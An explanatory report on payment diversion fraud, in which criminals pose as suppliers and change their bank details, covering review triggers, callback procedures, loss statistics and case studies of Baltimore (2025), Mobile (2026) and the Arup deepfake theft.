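# When an unusual payment should wait for human approval: changed supplier bank details and payment fraud

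## How supplier payments are diverted and where a check can stop them

Payment diversion fraud is the theft of money that an organisation owes to a supplier. The criminal poses as the supplier, usually by email, asks for future payments to go to a new account, and waits for the organisation to pay its bills. In the United States this is usually called business email compromise, a broader term for any fraud in which a criminal poses by email as a supplier, colleague or executive to redirect a payment. British banks call it an invoice and mandate scam.

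Accounts payable is the department or system that pays an organisation's suppliers. Much of the process runs without human review, because a large city, for example, may pay thousands of invoices a month, and its staff cannot telephone the supplier about each one. Someone must therefore decide in advance which changes and payments a person will check. A *review trigger* is the condition that sends a change or payment to a person before it takes effect. If nothing can happen until that person approves, the arrangement has a *human in the loop*. Choosing triggers is hard because genuine suppliers also make unusual requests. They change banks, and they tend to announce it by email, as criminals do.

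### From the invoice to the receiving account

A hypothetical contractor resurfaces roads for a town. Before the first payment, accounts payable enters the contractor's details, including its bank account, in the *vendor master file*, where the town keeps its supplier records. Months later the contractor invoices the town for $80,000. Software compares the invoice with the purchase order and an engineer's written acceptance of the finished work, a check called a three-way match. The figures agree, so the invoice goes to a manager, who approves it because the town ordered the work and received it. On payment day the software compiles the approved invoices into a payment file, which lists amounts and destination accounts, and sends it to the town's bank. The account numbers normally come from the vendor master file. The bank confirms that the file came from an authorised user and that the town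 has the money, then sends the $80,000 to the receiving bank, which credits the account.

Now suppose somebody stole the password to the contractor's mailbox and, three weeks before payment day, used it to email accounts payable and ask the town to use a different account. This is a *bank-detail change*. If a clerk enters it, every later step can work as designed and the criminal still gets the money. The invoice is real and matches the order. The manager is right to approve it, since the town does owe $80,000. The payment file carries the account number on record, and the bank follows a valid instruction from its customer. No step after the clerk's entry requires anyone to check whose account it is. A second or third approver of the invoice would only confirm the debt again. Baltimore lost money in roughly this way in 2025, after three approvals and no call to the supplier.

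Sometimes the invoice is fake as well as the bank details. The Association for Financial Professionals (AFP, 2026), a US society for corporate treasury staff, described one such case in its yearly survey of payments fraud. A scammer took over a key supplier's mailbox and sent invented invoices, which passed all the normal approval steps. Meanwhile, the scammer asked for the supplier's bank details to be changed, and someone entered the new ones before the treasury department could confirm them.

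The standard defence is a *callback*, which means confirming the request by contacting the supplier on a number the organisation held before the request arrived. The number must predate the request because a fraudster can include their own number in it. Another of AFP's respondents described an accounts payable team that phoned to confirm a client's new bank details but used the number in the email, which the fraudster had supplied. Two accidents saved the money. The system failed to update the details properly, so the first payment went to the right account. When the fraudster complained, the organisation sent a wire transfer, which came back because the fraudulent account could not accept wires. The organisation spoke to the real client only after the wire was returned.

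The receiving bank can occasionally stop a diverted payment. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), compiled from complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, describes one such case. In March 2025 a house buyer in Missouri sent $1.3 million to an account that criminals were using to collect stolen money. The account's owner was the victim of a different scam and had instructions to send $1 million on to Hong Kong. The FBI got the account frozen. When a city government office in Oregon wired more than $6 million to the same account in April, the receiving bank therefore queried the payment with the sending bank, which recalled it. An organisation can hardly plan on such a check, because this one depended on an earlier victim the city could not have known about.

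### Three kinds of review trigger

The simplest trigger for human approval is any change to a supplier's bank details, regardless of the size of the next invoice. Legitimate changes will also trigger it, such as when a supplier moves to a bank with lower fees or closes an old account after a merger. Changes to a supplier's telephone number or email address should also require approval, because a criminal who gets a new number on file can then answer the call made to verify new bank details. In AFP's survey, 96% of organisations said they had policies for verifying changes to invoices, bank details and contact details, and 94% said they verified transfer requests by calling a number from official records.

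An amount trigger fires when a payment reaches a set value, its *threshold*. A yearly insurance premium would set it off, as would the final invoice for a new bridge. Senior sign-off above a threshold is as common as the callback (94% of AFP's respondents have it), but 52% of them rated it very effective, against 63% for the callback. The lower rating seems right, because although a threshold limits how much can leave in one payment, a large sum is weak evidence that the wrong person owns the account. The *Annual Fraud Report 2026* from UK Finance, the banking trade body, observes that businesses make genuine high-value payments more regularly, which makes a fraudulent one harder to spot.

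Thresholds also miss frauds spread across several payments. AFP's *The 2026 Payments Fraud Outlook* (2026) describes an organisation that made three payments totalling $150,000 after what looked like a routine request from a trusted supplier. It recovered $915, so its *net loss* (the money diverted before discovery minus the money recovered) was $149,085. None of the three payments would have reached a sign-off limit of $150,000.

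The last kind of trigger is a score from a statistical model fitted to past payments. The model uses facts such as the age of the account on file, the country of the receiving bank and the size of the invoice compared with the supplier's earlier ones to score how unusual the payment is or how likely it is to be fraudulent. The organisation chooses the score at which a person reviews the payment. A model can combine many weak signs, whereas a fixed rule uses one, but this also makes its false alarms more varied. After a flood, a town might hire a roofing firm it has never used, receive a large invoice within the week, and find that the firm wants payment the same day into an account opened last month. Each of those facts would raise the score, even though the firm could be honest.

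Few finance departments seem to have got this far on their own. Only 17% of organisations told AFP that they used AI against payments fraud, and the others mainly cited cost, immature technology, and reliance on existing controls or their banks. The figure covers only organisations' own use of AI, so a company whose bank scores its payments could still have answered no.

### Checking the change or checking the payment

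These triggers act at different points, and reviewers check different things at each. Someone checking a bank-detail change has to establish whether the supplier really wants to be paid into this account. Someone approving a payment usually has to establish whether the organisation owes the money, but confirming that doesn't show who owns the account.

It is generally better to check the change of bank details than the payments that follow. The change happens once, often well before any money is due, and a single call to the right number can settle it, whereas payments recur and have deadlines. A false change that gets through also keeps diverting money until somebody notices, and AFP found that notification by the supplier is among the most common ways organisations detect fraud. In the UK's figures for 2025, 1,217 business accounts hit by invoice or mandate scams made 2,092 fraudulent payments,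 or about 1.7 each.

An organisation that checks only changes to bank details will miss frauds that do not involve one. A criminal may set up a fictitious supplier, or impersonate the chief executive and demand an urgent transfer to a new account. Clerks also make mistakes with callbacks, so the first payment after a change is worth a second check. The reviewer needs to see the invoice, when the account changed, who requested the change, who confirmed it, and which phone number they used. A *hold*, a temporary stop on a change or payment, gives the reviewer time to check these details. AFP recommends set turnaround times for payments, partly to allow time for such checks, and close examination of anything marked as an emergency.

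If the reviewer cannot settle the matter, the next step is *escalation*, which means stopping the action and passing the decision, with the evidence, to someone who has the authority to make it. If a clerk only forwards the supplier's email to a manager, the manager doesn't have that evidence and will probably approve the request.

### False alarms, missed fraud and base rates

The supplier that changed banks and the roofing firm are *false positives*, legitimate changes or payments that a trigger has flagged as suspect. Each one takes staff time to check and may delay the supplier's payment, which can be serious for a small firm. The opposite error is missed fraud, which happens when no trigger fires or when a reviewer approves a fraudulent request that was flagged. Lowering a trigger's threshold catches more fraud but also stops more legitimate payments, and raising it does the reverse.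 No setting avoids both errors unless fraudulent and legitimate cases look completely different, which criminals work to prevent.

How many of the alarms are false depends heavily on the *base rate*, the share of all changes or payments that are fraudulent. If fraud is rare, most of the payments a model flags will be honest even if it rarely errs, because there are so many more honest payments. An event trigger is an extreme case, since it stops every change, honest or fraudulent. This is tolerable because a supplier changes its bank far less often than it sends an invoice.

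A long run of honest cases can also make the people doing the checking less careful. A clerk whose last two hundred callbacks all reached real suppliers has good reason to expect the next request to be real too. The lapses that AFP collected fit this explanation, though it is a guess that this is what caused them. Several involved teams that had a callback procedure and skipped it, or that confirmed the change by email, sometimes in the same thread as the request. The 94% of survey respondents who said they use callbacks were describing a procedure, and the share of changes for which someone actually makes the call could be much lower.

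### How much money is lost

The largest published figure comes from the FBI, which received 24,768 complaints of business email compromise in 2025, with losses of $3.05 billion, or about $123,000 per complaint. Only investment fraud cost the FBI's complainants more. Losses from business email compromise were $2.95 billion in 2023 and $2.77 billion in 2024, so the total has stayed fairly stable, though the number of complaints rose by 16% in the last year.

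That $3.05 billion covers more than diverted supplier payments. The FBI's definition includes individuals as well as businesses, and fraud by telephone and virtual meeting. Its examples include house buyers who wired their money to a false title company or false attorneys. The figure also leaves out victims who never filed a complaint. The FBI's recovery team tried to freeze $1.16 billion across 3,900 incidents in 2025 and froze $679 million, or 58%. Those incidents include other kinds of fraud and are only the ones in which the team acted, so a reader can't work out the net loss from these figures.

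AFP's survey measures how many organisations face attempted or actual payments fraud, but gives no total in dollars. In January 2026, 465 treasury staff responded, and 76% reported such fraud during 2025. A failed attempt counts the same as a theft, and the 76% includes cheque fraud, which 58% of organisations reported. The survey went to AFP's members and prospective members, who presumably take more interest in the subject than most.

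AFP is inconsistent about the base for the survey's best-known figure, that business email compromise affected 74% of organisations. It states the figure as a share of all organisations, but its chart of attack types gives the base as organisations that had experienced payments fraud. If the chart is right, the share of all respondents is nearer 56%, which is still more than half.

UK Finance comes closest to measuring the fraud described here. Its members, mostly banks, recorded 2,305 invoice and mandate scams in 2025, with losses of £41.3 million. Both numbers are the lowest since the series began in 2020, when losses were £68.8 million. Business accounts lost £28.0 million of the 2025 total in 1,217 cases, an average of about £23,000 each. The rest came from personal accounts, such as those of people who paid a fake builder or solicitor. Victims got back 48% of the money overall, but businesses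 got back only £10.6 million, or 38%.

These losses are counted before any recovery. UK Finance counts each defrauded account as a case, and only if money was lost, so its figures exclude frauds that a callback stopped. It lists impersonation of a chief executive separately (£5.6 million in 197 cases), although the FBI would count that as business email compromise. The two UK categories together are still a very small fraction of the American total, and it is unclear how much of the gap reflects different counting methods rather than different amounts of fraud.

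The fall in invoice scams also runs against the general trend. Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026) reports UK Finance figures showing that losses from all frauds that trick the account holder into authorising a payment rose 22% year on year, to £316 million, in the first half of 2026. The article gives no separate figure for invoice and mandate scams, so it doesn't show whether their decline has continued.

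Someone setting a review trigger can't use these figures to work out what share of bank-detail changes or supplier payments are fraudulent. The figures count complaints, organisations and defrauded accounts, but not the honest changes and payments that went through in the same year. Open Banking (2026), which monitors UK payments made through open banking services, reports materially lower fraud rates for businesses than for consumers, but it covers only one payment channel. An organisation will have to estimate the rate for its own suppliers from its own records.

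## Baltimore, 2025: three approvals and no call to the supplier

In February and March 2025, the city of Baltimore sent two payments totaling $1.52 million to a criminal posing as an employee of one of its contractors. Three accounts payable employees had each approved a step that made this possible, and none of them had phoned the contractor. Isabel Mercedes Cumming, the city's inspector general, questioned the staff and published her findings that August, so we can examine what each person could have known at each approval.

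### What each employee saw

Erika McClammy, the deputy comptroller, told The Baltimore Banner that the impostor first wrote to city finance staff in October or November 2024. On 9 December, the impostor submitted a supplier contact form for Workday, the software Baltimore uses for supplier records. The form named a real employee of the contractor but gave an email address outside the company. According to Security Boulevard's *Scammer Spoofs a City Supplier, Steals $1.5 Million From Baltimore* (2025), the contractor's president later confirmed that this employee had no role in the company's finances.

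An accounts payable employee approved the form two days later, relying only on the form itself, which contained some incorrect information. The employee told investigators that the department's protocol did not include contacting the supplier or verifying email addresses. According to Payment Expert's *How a fraudster stole over $800,000 from Baltimore City* (2025), the contractor's record already listed a different, verified contact, and a message to that person would very likely have ended the fraud in December. Instead, the impostor got access to the contractor's Workday account.

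They tried to change the bank details more than once the same day. The papers they sent included a cheque with "void" written across it. American suppliers often send a voided cheque to prove their account details, because it shows the account number and the holder's name. Anyone with a printer can make one, and this one was forged. Reutter (2025), in *Employee lapses led to a $1.5 million theft by a cybercrook*, reports that the employee who had approved the contact form also accepted the cheque. That added a new account to the contractor's record, but the city was still paying into the old one.

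The other two approvals came on 10 January 2025, three days after the impostor filed another change request. Both employees told Cumming's office that they did not recall viewing the supporting document, which was the forged cheque. Policy would not have helped them much if they had, because it set out no steps for verifying a new account, and the department kept no list of the people at each supplier who could ask for one. By then, the record showed that the contact was a month old, used a personal email address, and had been asking for a new bank account since the day the city accepted them. Each of those facts could be innocent, but together they made a strong case for phoning the supplier, and nobody seems to have considered them together.

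The account was on file but not active, and the impostor kept emailing staff to ask them to switch to it. One of the January approvers made the switch on 19 February. The city paid $803,384.44 into the account on 21 February and $721,236.60 on 10 March. The first payment came more than ten weeks after the contact form, so the staff can't have skipped the call for lack of time.

### How the bank noticed

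Officials told the Banner that the receiving bank flagged the payment because the account holder's name did not match that of the company the city meant to pay. That bank called the city's bank, which alerted the finance department on 13 March. Accounts payable staff then contacted the real contractor, which did not know that anyone had changed its details, according to CBS News' *Baltimore lost $800,000 in vendor payment fraud scheme, inspector general finds*.

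The bank froze the March payment and sent it back. The February payment had gone to the same account, presumably with the same mismatch, but that money had left before anyone queried it. The city therefore had a net loss of $803,384.44 before any insurance payout, and still had to pay the contractor. Some banks now compare the names before the money leaves, when the check is far more useful.

The city's response was also slow. Cumming's office learned of the theft six days after the finance department. Accounts payable tried to reach the police cybercrime unit but used outdated contact details, and on 31 March the inspector general's staff contacted law enforcement themselves. The comptroller's office, which runs accounts payable, told the press that the impostor had bypassed the city's location controls using a Starlink satellite connection, but the city's IT staff told Cumming's investigators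 that Starlink had made no difference.

### A rule the city had already made

McClammy also said the employees had broken no city policies, since the impostor had supplied all the documents needed to change an account. Cumming found "a lack of internal policies and procedures" for verifying suppliers. The two statements are consistent, because staff can't break a rule their department never gave them. But Cumming also found that controls set up after earlier frauds were not in use. This was the third time since 2019 that the city had paid a criminal in this way.

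The 2019 fraud was the simplest. According to the Baltimore Office of the Inspector General's *Investigative Report Synopsis* (2020), someone sent in a form that moved a supplier's payments to a different bank and replaced its point of contact. A clerk entered the change on 30 April, and the city sent $62,377.50 to the new account in two payments. When the supplier complained, staff could see in the system that the money had gone out, and they told the supplier to be patient. The accounting software's audit log was switched off, so it took weeks to work out who had made the change. Insurance covered the whole loss.

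In December 2020, Henry Raymond, then the finance director, responded by requiring more supervisory sign-off and a monthly report of changes to supplier records. According to Baltimore Brew's *Online thief bamboozles Baltimore out of $62,000* (2020), he warned that the city could not switch on the audit log without risking a crash, and that full assurance would have to wait for Workday. Two weeks after the inspector general's report came out, the same bureau changed another supplier's bank details at a criminal's request.

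This time the criminal controlled the mailbox of an employee at the supplier and had set up rules in it so that they could write to the city without the supplier knowing. The city sent a payment on 22 December, but the receiving bank flagged it as fraudulent and returned it. Despite this clear warning, when the criminal asked on 5 January 2021 to use an account at another bank, and sent a bank letter and a voided cheque as support, the city paid $376,213.10 into it two days later. CBS News' *OIG Report* adds that somebody claiming to be the supplier's chief financial officer had phoned the finance department to discuss the change. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Baltimore Conned Out of $375k*, staff accepted that call instead of calling the supplier themselves. A monthly report of changes is too infrequent to stop a payment made within two days of a change.

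After this earlier fraud, the finance department required its employees to verify bank changes independently with an executive at the supplier, according to Government Technology's *Report Confirms Baltimore, Md., Was Duped by Phishing Scam* (2022). If anyone had followed that rule in January 2025, the 2025 fraud would probably have failed.

The rule seems to have disappeared in a reorganisation. Accounts payable moved from the finance department to the comptroller's office in January 2023, and its director, Timothy Goldsby, conceded that the recommended controls "were not fully institutionalized" before the move. The comptroller's managers told Cumming that the city may have made changes in its old accounting system but had not carried them over to Workday. So McClammy was probably right about the rules her staff were working under, but the city had already learned from a $376,213.10 loss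 that it needed different ones.

### Why the extra approvals added so little

Requiring two people to approve a change, usually called dual approval, protects against dishonest staff by stopping one employee from entering their own account number and paying themselves. Many cities need it. Auditors in Jacksonville found that the employee who created payments had also made most of the changes to suppliers' bank details, and auditors in College Station found that some staff could both enter and approve such changes alone.

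Baltimore had dual approval for the new account in 2025, but the thief was an outsider with a forged cheque, and the second approver had no better evidence about the cheque than the first. Extra reviewers help little in that position. Suppose, for illustration, that 70% of forged cheques are too good for anyone to spot by looking, and that each reviewer has an even chance of spotting any of the others. One reviewer then misses 85% of the forgeries, two miss 77.5%, three miss about 74%, and ten still miss about 70%. In general, *n* reviewers miss a share *q* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *q* is the share of perfect forgeries and *p* is each reviewer's chance of spotting an imperfect one. This share never falls below *q*.

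With one reviewer, adding a phone call to the supplier that exposes nine frauds in ten would cut the share of frauds missed from 85% to 8.5%. This assumes that the call's success doesn't depend on the quality of the cheque.

The calculation also favors dual approval by assuming that every reviewer checks the request. A reviewer who knows that a colleague will also approve it has less reason to open the attachment. This may have happened on 10 January, though neither employee is on record as giving that explanation.

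Baltimore now verifies all banking changes by phone, according to CBS News, which also lists a 48-hour wait, automated alerts, daily monitoring and limits on who can approve sensitive changes among the new safeguards. The phone call is the most important of these. The 2025 impostor waited more than ten weeks for the money, so another 48 hours would have made no difference unless somebody used the time to check. An alert to the contractor's existing contact might well have worked in 2025, but in 2021 the criminal's mailbox rules could have hidden it.

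### How to make the call

The following callback procedure targets the points at which Baltimore's checks failed.

1. The clerk who receives the request records it as pending and leaves the old account active. A colleague who has not dealt with the requester takes over the check. Baltimore's staff had exchanged emails with the impostor for months, and people in that position are badly placed to doubt the person they have been helping.
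2. The colleague finds a phone number that the organisation held before the requester first made contact, such as the one in the signed contract. In January 2025 a call to the newest contact in the contractor's record could have gone straight to the impostor.
3. The colleague dials that number and asks for somebody on the supplier's list of authorised people, preferably not the person named in the request. The supplier has to provide this list when it signs the contract, because a list that arrives with the change request proves nothing.
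4. The colleague asks whether the company is changing its bank, who requested it, and what the last four digits of the new account are. Reading the number out and asking whether it is correct invites a busy person to say yes. If the record has a new contact, the colleague asks about that person too.
5. The colleague writes down the time, the number dialled, where the number came from, who answered and what they said. The approver reads this note and rejects the change if it is missing or if the number came from the request.
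6. If nobody answers, the change stays on hold and the colleague tries another contact from before the request. If somebody rings back, the colleague thanks them, hangs up and dials the number on file. If an invoice falls due in the meantime, the colleague escalates to a named manager, who chooses between paying the old account and paying late.

Paying the old account is usually safer, because the money should come back if the account has closed. Baltimore did not get back most of the money it sent to criminals' accounts.

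The note also makes dual approval more useful. The second person now checks whether a colleague made a call and used a reliable number, rather than looking at the same cheque again. A careful person can do both checks correctly.

### When the voice or face is fake

Cheap software can now copy a voice from a short recording, so a phone call might seem as easy to forge as a cheque. The usual example is the January 2024 theft from Arup, a British engineering firm.

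A finance employee in Arup's Hong Kong office received a message that seemed to come from the firm's chief financial officer in Britain, asking for a secret transaction. Fortune (2024) reported that he was suspicious at first but put his doubts aside after a video call with the chief financial officer and other colleagues. All of them were deepfakes, imitations generated by AI. Police said the criminals had worked from publicly available video and audio, according to Hong Kong Free Press (2024). The employee made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million (US$25.6 million) to five bank accounts over a week, as reported in the South China Morning Post's *UK multinational Arup confirmed as victim of HK$200 million deepfake scam*.

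The fake was cruder than that summary suggests. In *LCQ9*, a written answer to a legislator in June 2024, Hong Kong's security secretary said the criminals had recorded the meeting in advance. Nobody on the screen could respond to the employee, so an unexpected question might have exposed the fraud. The fraudster gave instructions, ended the meeting on a pretext and sent the rest by instant message.

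Hong Kong's police recommend questions of that kind and also suggest asking the person to turn their head. Both tests rely on weaknesses in deepfake software, so they will get less reliable as it improves. Rob Greig, Arup's chief information officer, said in the World Economic Forum's *‘This happens more frequently than people realize’* (2025) that he had tried to make a live deepfake of himself after the theft. It took him about 45 minutes with open-source software, and the result "wasn't particularly convincing", but he is not a specialist.

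Experiments suggest that listeners cannot reliably recognise cloned voices. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, cloned 220 people's voices with a commercial service and tested 604 listeners. One group heard pairs of clips and judged whether the same person was speaking. When both clips were real recordings of one person, the typical (median) listener said "same" every time. That fell to 83% when one clip was a clone of the same person's voice, and to 11% when the clips came from two different people with similar voices. Like a clerk taking a routine call, these listeners had not been told that a voice might be artificial. The other group knew, and judged whether single clips were real. They correctly identified 61% of the clones and 67% of the real voices, where guessing would give 50%.

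The clones in a newer study were less convincing. In *VIPBench* (2026), listeners who heard a real voice paired with its own clone answered "different" 41% of the time. But they also gave that answer about a fifth of the time when both recordings were real and from the same speaker, assuming each pair had a similar number of listeners. At those rates, a clerk judging by ear would accept most of the clones and turn away many honest suppliers. The clerk would also lack the reference recording that the listeners had.

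Those clips had no scam content. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) used the opening lines of scam calls, read by people or by commercial AI voices, and listeners were right only 37.5% of the time. This is weak evidence because the study had only 22 participants and 16 clips, and it used generic voices rather than copies of specific people's voices. The more useful finding is probably that listeners were often fairly confident when they were wrong.

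*A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) describes a large experiment in which listeners spotted about 73% of fake voices, and hearing examples beforehand improved this only slightly. Knowing the speaker may help more. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* tested listeners who did not know the speakers, and suggests that a friend or partner might be harder to fool. That could protect an employee who talks to their own finance director every day, but accounts payable staff will rarely know a supplier's finance director that well. The caller who posed as one in Baltimore in 2021 may not have needed voice-cloning software, since the staff had probably never heard the real finance director speak.

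So the payer shouldn't try to judge the voice. As *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026) points out, a voice can sound convincingly like someone and still not have come from them. A callback tests who answers a number that the payer already held. Even if a criminal has a perfect clone of the finance director's voice, the city will reach the real finance director when it calls the supplier's office. The Arup employee would have saved the money by contacting the company's headquarters before the first transfer. According to Business Insider, he contacted them about a week later and realized then that it was a scam.

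The same test applies to newer methods of verification. The Association for Financial Professionals' *From BEC to Deepfakes, Payments Fraud Is Only Getting More Sophisticated* (2026) describes a company that made new suppliers confirm their bank details on a recorded video call after someone used a deepfake to request a wire transfer over Slack, a workplace messaging service. The recording may help investigators later, but a video call did not prevent the fraud at Arup. Such a call protects the payer only if the payer sets it up through a contact it already trusts.

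Criminals can still beat a callback if they take over the supplier's phone line, or if a dishonest employee in the supplier's finance office answers the call. Both are much harder than forging a cheque or cloning a voice. For a very large contract, the organisation could reasonably confirm the change with a second person at the supplier, on a separate number that it also held before the request.

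## Mobile, 2026: a routine payment of $14.7 million

In October 2026 the city of Mobile, Alabama, sent $14.7 million to a criminal in a single payment, nearly ten times what Baltimore had sent in two. The money was a monthly instalment for the $300 million Regions Arena, which the contractor B.L. Harbert International is building downtown. The city owed Harbert the money and had a genuine invoice, but it sent the payment to the wrong account.

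### Four months of contact

Most of what is known comes from a city council meeting on 27 October, where Logan Gewin Jr., the finance director, and Mayor Spiro Cheriogotis explained the loss. Everett (2026) reported in *Mobile's finance chief says scammers worked City Hall for months* that somebody posing as the contractor first wrote to the finance department in May. The impostor and staff then exchanged emails, phone calls and documents, with real people's names copied in to make the messages look genuine. After about two months, Gewin said, staff trusted the impostor enough to change the contractor's details. At some point they also sent the impostor an invoice from the real Harbert.

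*Mobile, Alabama Wired $14.7 Million in Taxpayer Money to Fraudster* (Hoft, 2026) gives more exact dates from a timeline that the city released. The article appeared on a partisan site and is hostile to the city, but its dates fit Gewin's account. The first contact came on 22 May, and the city's bank put the new account into effect on 24 September. If Gewin's figure of two months is right, staff may have accepted a change weeks before it reached the bank.

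The instalment went out on Friday 2 October. The first questions about it came the following Wednesday, when the City of Mobile (2026) began announcing closures for Tropical Storm Isaias. By that Friday the storm was a hurricane and the city was under curfew, and the following Monday was a bank holiday. On 16 October, two weeks after the payment, Gewin learned that the money was gone.

*Mobile mayor announces employee fired, two placed on leave* (Everett, 2026) includes the mayor's statement that nobody had broken into the city's computers and that nothing pointed to an inside job. A fourth employee resigned in November, and the council voted unanimously for its own investigation, so the public account may still change. The theft has almost used up the arena budget's $15 million reserve, from which the city is paying Harbert. The city's insurance will cover only part of the loss, according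 to *FBI, Secret Service chase $14.7 million wired out of Mobile’s arena fund* (Everett, 2026). In October the mayor hoped to recover more through the criminal investigation, but the city does not appear to have announced any recovery since.

Gewin thought the invoice was one of the main problems. As the request moved up the chain, people saw a genuine Harbert invoice in the correspondence and took it as a sign that they were dealing with Harbert. The length of the correspondence also reassured them, though a patient fraudster can keep up a long exchange too. The invoice was the strongest evidence that the request was genuine, but a reviewer who asked how the requester had got each document would have found that the city's own staff had supplied it.

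### Why the amount raised no alarm

Gewin described the monthly payment as "clockwork". A test for unusual amounts compares a payment with the supplier's earlier ones, often by counting how many standard deviations it lies from their average. Suppose, using invented figures, that Harbert's instalments had averaged $14 million with a standard deviation of $2 million. The October payment would then have been 0.35 standard deviations above the average, and a test with a threshold of three would not have flagged it or any other increase to less than $20 million. Instalments on a large building rise and fall with the work, so any such test has to be fairly loose to avoid constant alerts.

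A statistical score that also used the age of the account might have done better, but this isn't certain, because a score adds up many signs and nearly all of them were reassuring here. The supplier was well known, the invoice was real, and the payment was for about the right sum at the usual time of the month. One bad sign can be outweighed by that many good ones, which is a reason to give it its own rule.

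Unlike a test for unusual amounts, a fixed limit below $14.7 million would have sent the October payment to a senior person, but presumably the earlier instalments too. Gewin said the mechanics of such payments are "simply below" the mayor's level, and the council's attorney said that neither the invoice nor a change in payment instructions would have come before the council. If they had, the council would have seen a genuine bill.

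### A trigger on the first payment to a new account

The rule that fits this case stops a payment when the organisation has not yet paid that supplier at that account. Before the payment file goes to the bank, software checks the account number on each line against the accounts where that supplier has confirmed receiving money. If there is no match, the software removes the line from the file and sends it to a reviewer, while the other payments go ahead.

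In Mobile, the rule would have let the earlier instalments through and held the October one for review. The reviewer would have seen that the account had been in effect for eight days, that the request came from somebody unknown to the city before May, and that no callback was recorded. One call to the number in the construction contract would very likely have shown whether the request was genuine. The rule would also require few reviews for a supplier like Harbert. A contractor that receives twelve instalments a year and changes its bank once would trigger one review, whereas a million-dollar limit would stop all twelve payments. New suppliers would also trigger reviews, which adds work but catches some fake suppliers.

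The rule works only if the software compares the account that will actually receive the money. In Mobile the change took effect at the city's bank, and if the bank held its own copy of the account details, a check of only the vendor master file could have missed it.

The other question is how long an account counts as new. If one successful payment is enough to end that status, a criminal can wait for a $900 invoice to be paid to the account, and the $14.7 million then counts as the second payment. Baltimore's second diverted payment went out 17 days after the first and would also have passed under that rule. It is safer to treat the account as new until the supplier, reached through contact details from before the change, confirms that money has arrived.

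This trigger duplicates work in a department that verifies every change properly, but people sometimes skip the call. Hilliard, Ohio, already had a verification protocol when a staff member changed a company's bank details after an email on 19 December. The city later disclosed that nobody had followed the protocol and that it had paid $218,992.06 to the new account the next day.

### Cheques for a million dollars or more

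Cheriogotis proposed instead that any payment with "two commas in it", meaning a million dollars or more, should be made by hand-delivered cheque.

There is a reasonable case for this limit. It caps what the city can lose in one electronic payment. Few payments are that large, so the extra work is manageable. At $14.7 million a month, about twenty instalments would pay for the whole arena. A clerk can also apply the rule without judging whether a payment looks suspicious, which matters when the impostor has spent months avoiding suspicion. The limit would probably have stopped this fraud, because an employee who took the cheque to Harbert's office would have handed it to Harbert.

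The rule's main weakness is that most of the similar thefts from American local governments described here fell below its limit. Both of Baltimore's 2025 payments were under a million dollars. 256 Today's *Arab city officials investigating $432K fraud tied to recreation center construction* reports that Arab, Alabama, lost $432,739.21 to somebody posing as an officer of the firm building its recreation centre. The Miami Herald's *A con man stole $700,000 from a Florida city* describes how Naples, Florida, wired that sum to someone posing as a builder, and Beckman (2017) reported that Sedgwick County, Kansas, lost $566,000 in 2016. A coastal town in South Carolina that lost $545,000 is now arguing with its contractor over which of them must bear the loss, according to the National Law Review's *$545,000 Wire Fraud Raises the Stakes for Contract Payments* (2026). These cases made the news and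 are not a random sample, and the rule would have covered the Oregon office that wired more than $6 million in 2025, but a loss far below the limit can still badly hurt a small town.

Criminals can also stay under a limit they know about, and Mobile's mayor announced the city's limit at a press conference. An impostor could split $14.7 million into fifteen payments of $980,000, but would have to persuade staff to pay one invoice in fifteen parts. That sounds difficult, so it would be easier to impersonate a supplier with smaller bills. A running total handles both tactics better than a limit on single payments. The software adds up everything sent to an account since the supplier's bank details changed and stops when the total reaches the limit. In Baltimore, a million-dollar limit on the running total would have stopped the second payment, although the bank recovered that one anyway.

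Cheques have their own risks. In January 2025, somebody impersonating a contractor asked the city of Mercer Island, Washington, to change the contractor's postal address. Staff made the change and posted a cheque for $420,350.94 to the criminal, according to the City of Mercer Island's *Notice to the Community*. This was the same fraud as Mobile's, but with an address instead of an account number. Cheques can also be stolen in the post. *Two Mobile Defendants Sentenced to Prison for Massive Counterfeit Check Fraud Scheme* (2025), a press release from the US Postal Service's inspector general, describes a worker at a Mobile post office who stole hundreds of high-value business cheques and sold them to an accomplice.

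Hand delivery avoids the post, but it protects the payment only if the address is right. If a courier takes the cheque to a "new office" named in last month's email, the city is exposed to the same fraud. Nina Dortch, a resident, told the council at the October meeting that "a hand-delivered check is not a financial safeguard". That is a little too harsh, because taking a cheque to an address the city already knew serves the same purpose as a callback. A phone call offers the same protection at any amount, and the contractor can still be paid electronically. The amount is more useful for deciding which changes deserve a second call.

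### Three days to get the money back

Mobile had sent money to a criminal once before. Cheriogotis told the council on 27 October that the city had been able to "claw that money back" because it acted within a 72-hour window. The council had not heard about the incident until then.

Speed matters because a bank can freeze only the money still in the account, and criminals try to move it quickly. Baltimore recovered one of its two payments, which was three days old when the alarm was raised, but not the other, which was twenty days old.

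Seventy-two hours is only a rule of thumb, and some recoveries take longer. Mercer Island's police seized $216,405.77 in April 2025 and another $98,593.18 in August, together 75% of the stolen cheque. They needed warrants and spent months tracing money across state lines, and the FBI declined the case because the net loss was too small.

Recovery is possible across borders as well. On 28 April 2026, a commodity trading company in Singapore received an email announcing a supplier's new bank account. The sender's domain matched the supplier's except for two swapped letters. The company paid US$6.6 million the next day and discovered the fraud when the real supplier said it had never changed banks. The Singapore police recovered the money with help from other countries. This account comes from *供應商說要換收款帳戶* (2026), which a Taiwanese email-hosting company wrote for Taiwan's Central News Agency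 (中央社), citing the police. The article doesn't give the date the supplier spoke up, so it's unclear how much time the police had.

Mobile's 72-hour window ran from Friday 2 October to Monday 5 October, and the first questions came on the Wednesday. Gewin said the hurricane had distracted the contractor, the city and others for four or five days. That may well have hampered the investigators, but it can't explain why the city missed the first three days, most of which fell on a weekend.

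Organisations usually discover the fraud late because they wait for the supplier to complain, and suppliers are used to being paid late. The table compares the dates given by the City of Hilliard, Sedgwick County and the Miami Herald with those for Baltimore and Mobile. The first column counts from the day the new account took effect for Baltimore and Mobile, and from the day of the request for the others.

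| Place | Days from change to payment | Days from payment to discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Hilliard, Ohio | 1 | 8 to 16 |
| Baltimore, 2025 (first payment) | 2 | 20 |
| Mobile, Alabama | 8 | 14 (first questions after 5) |
| Sedgwick County, Kansas | 13 | 19 |
| Naples, Florida | 17 | 21 |

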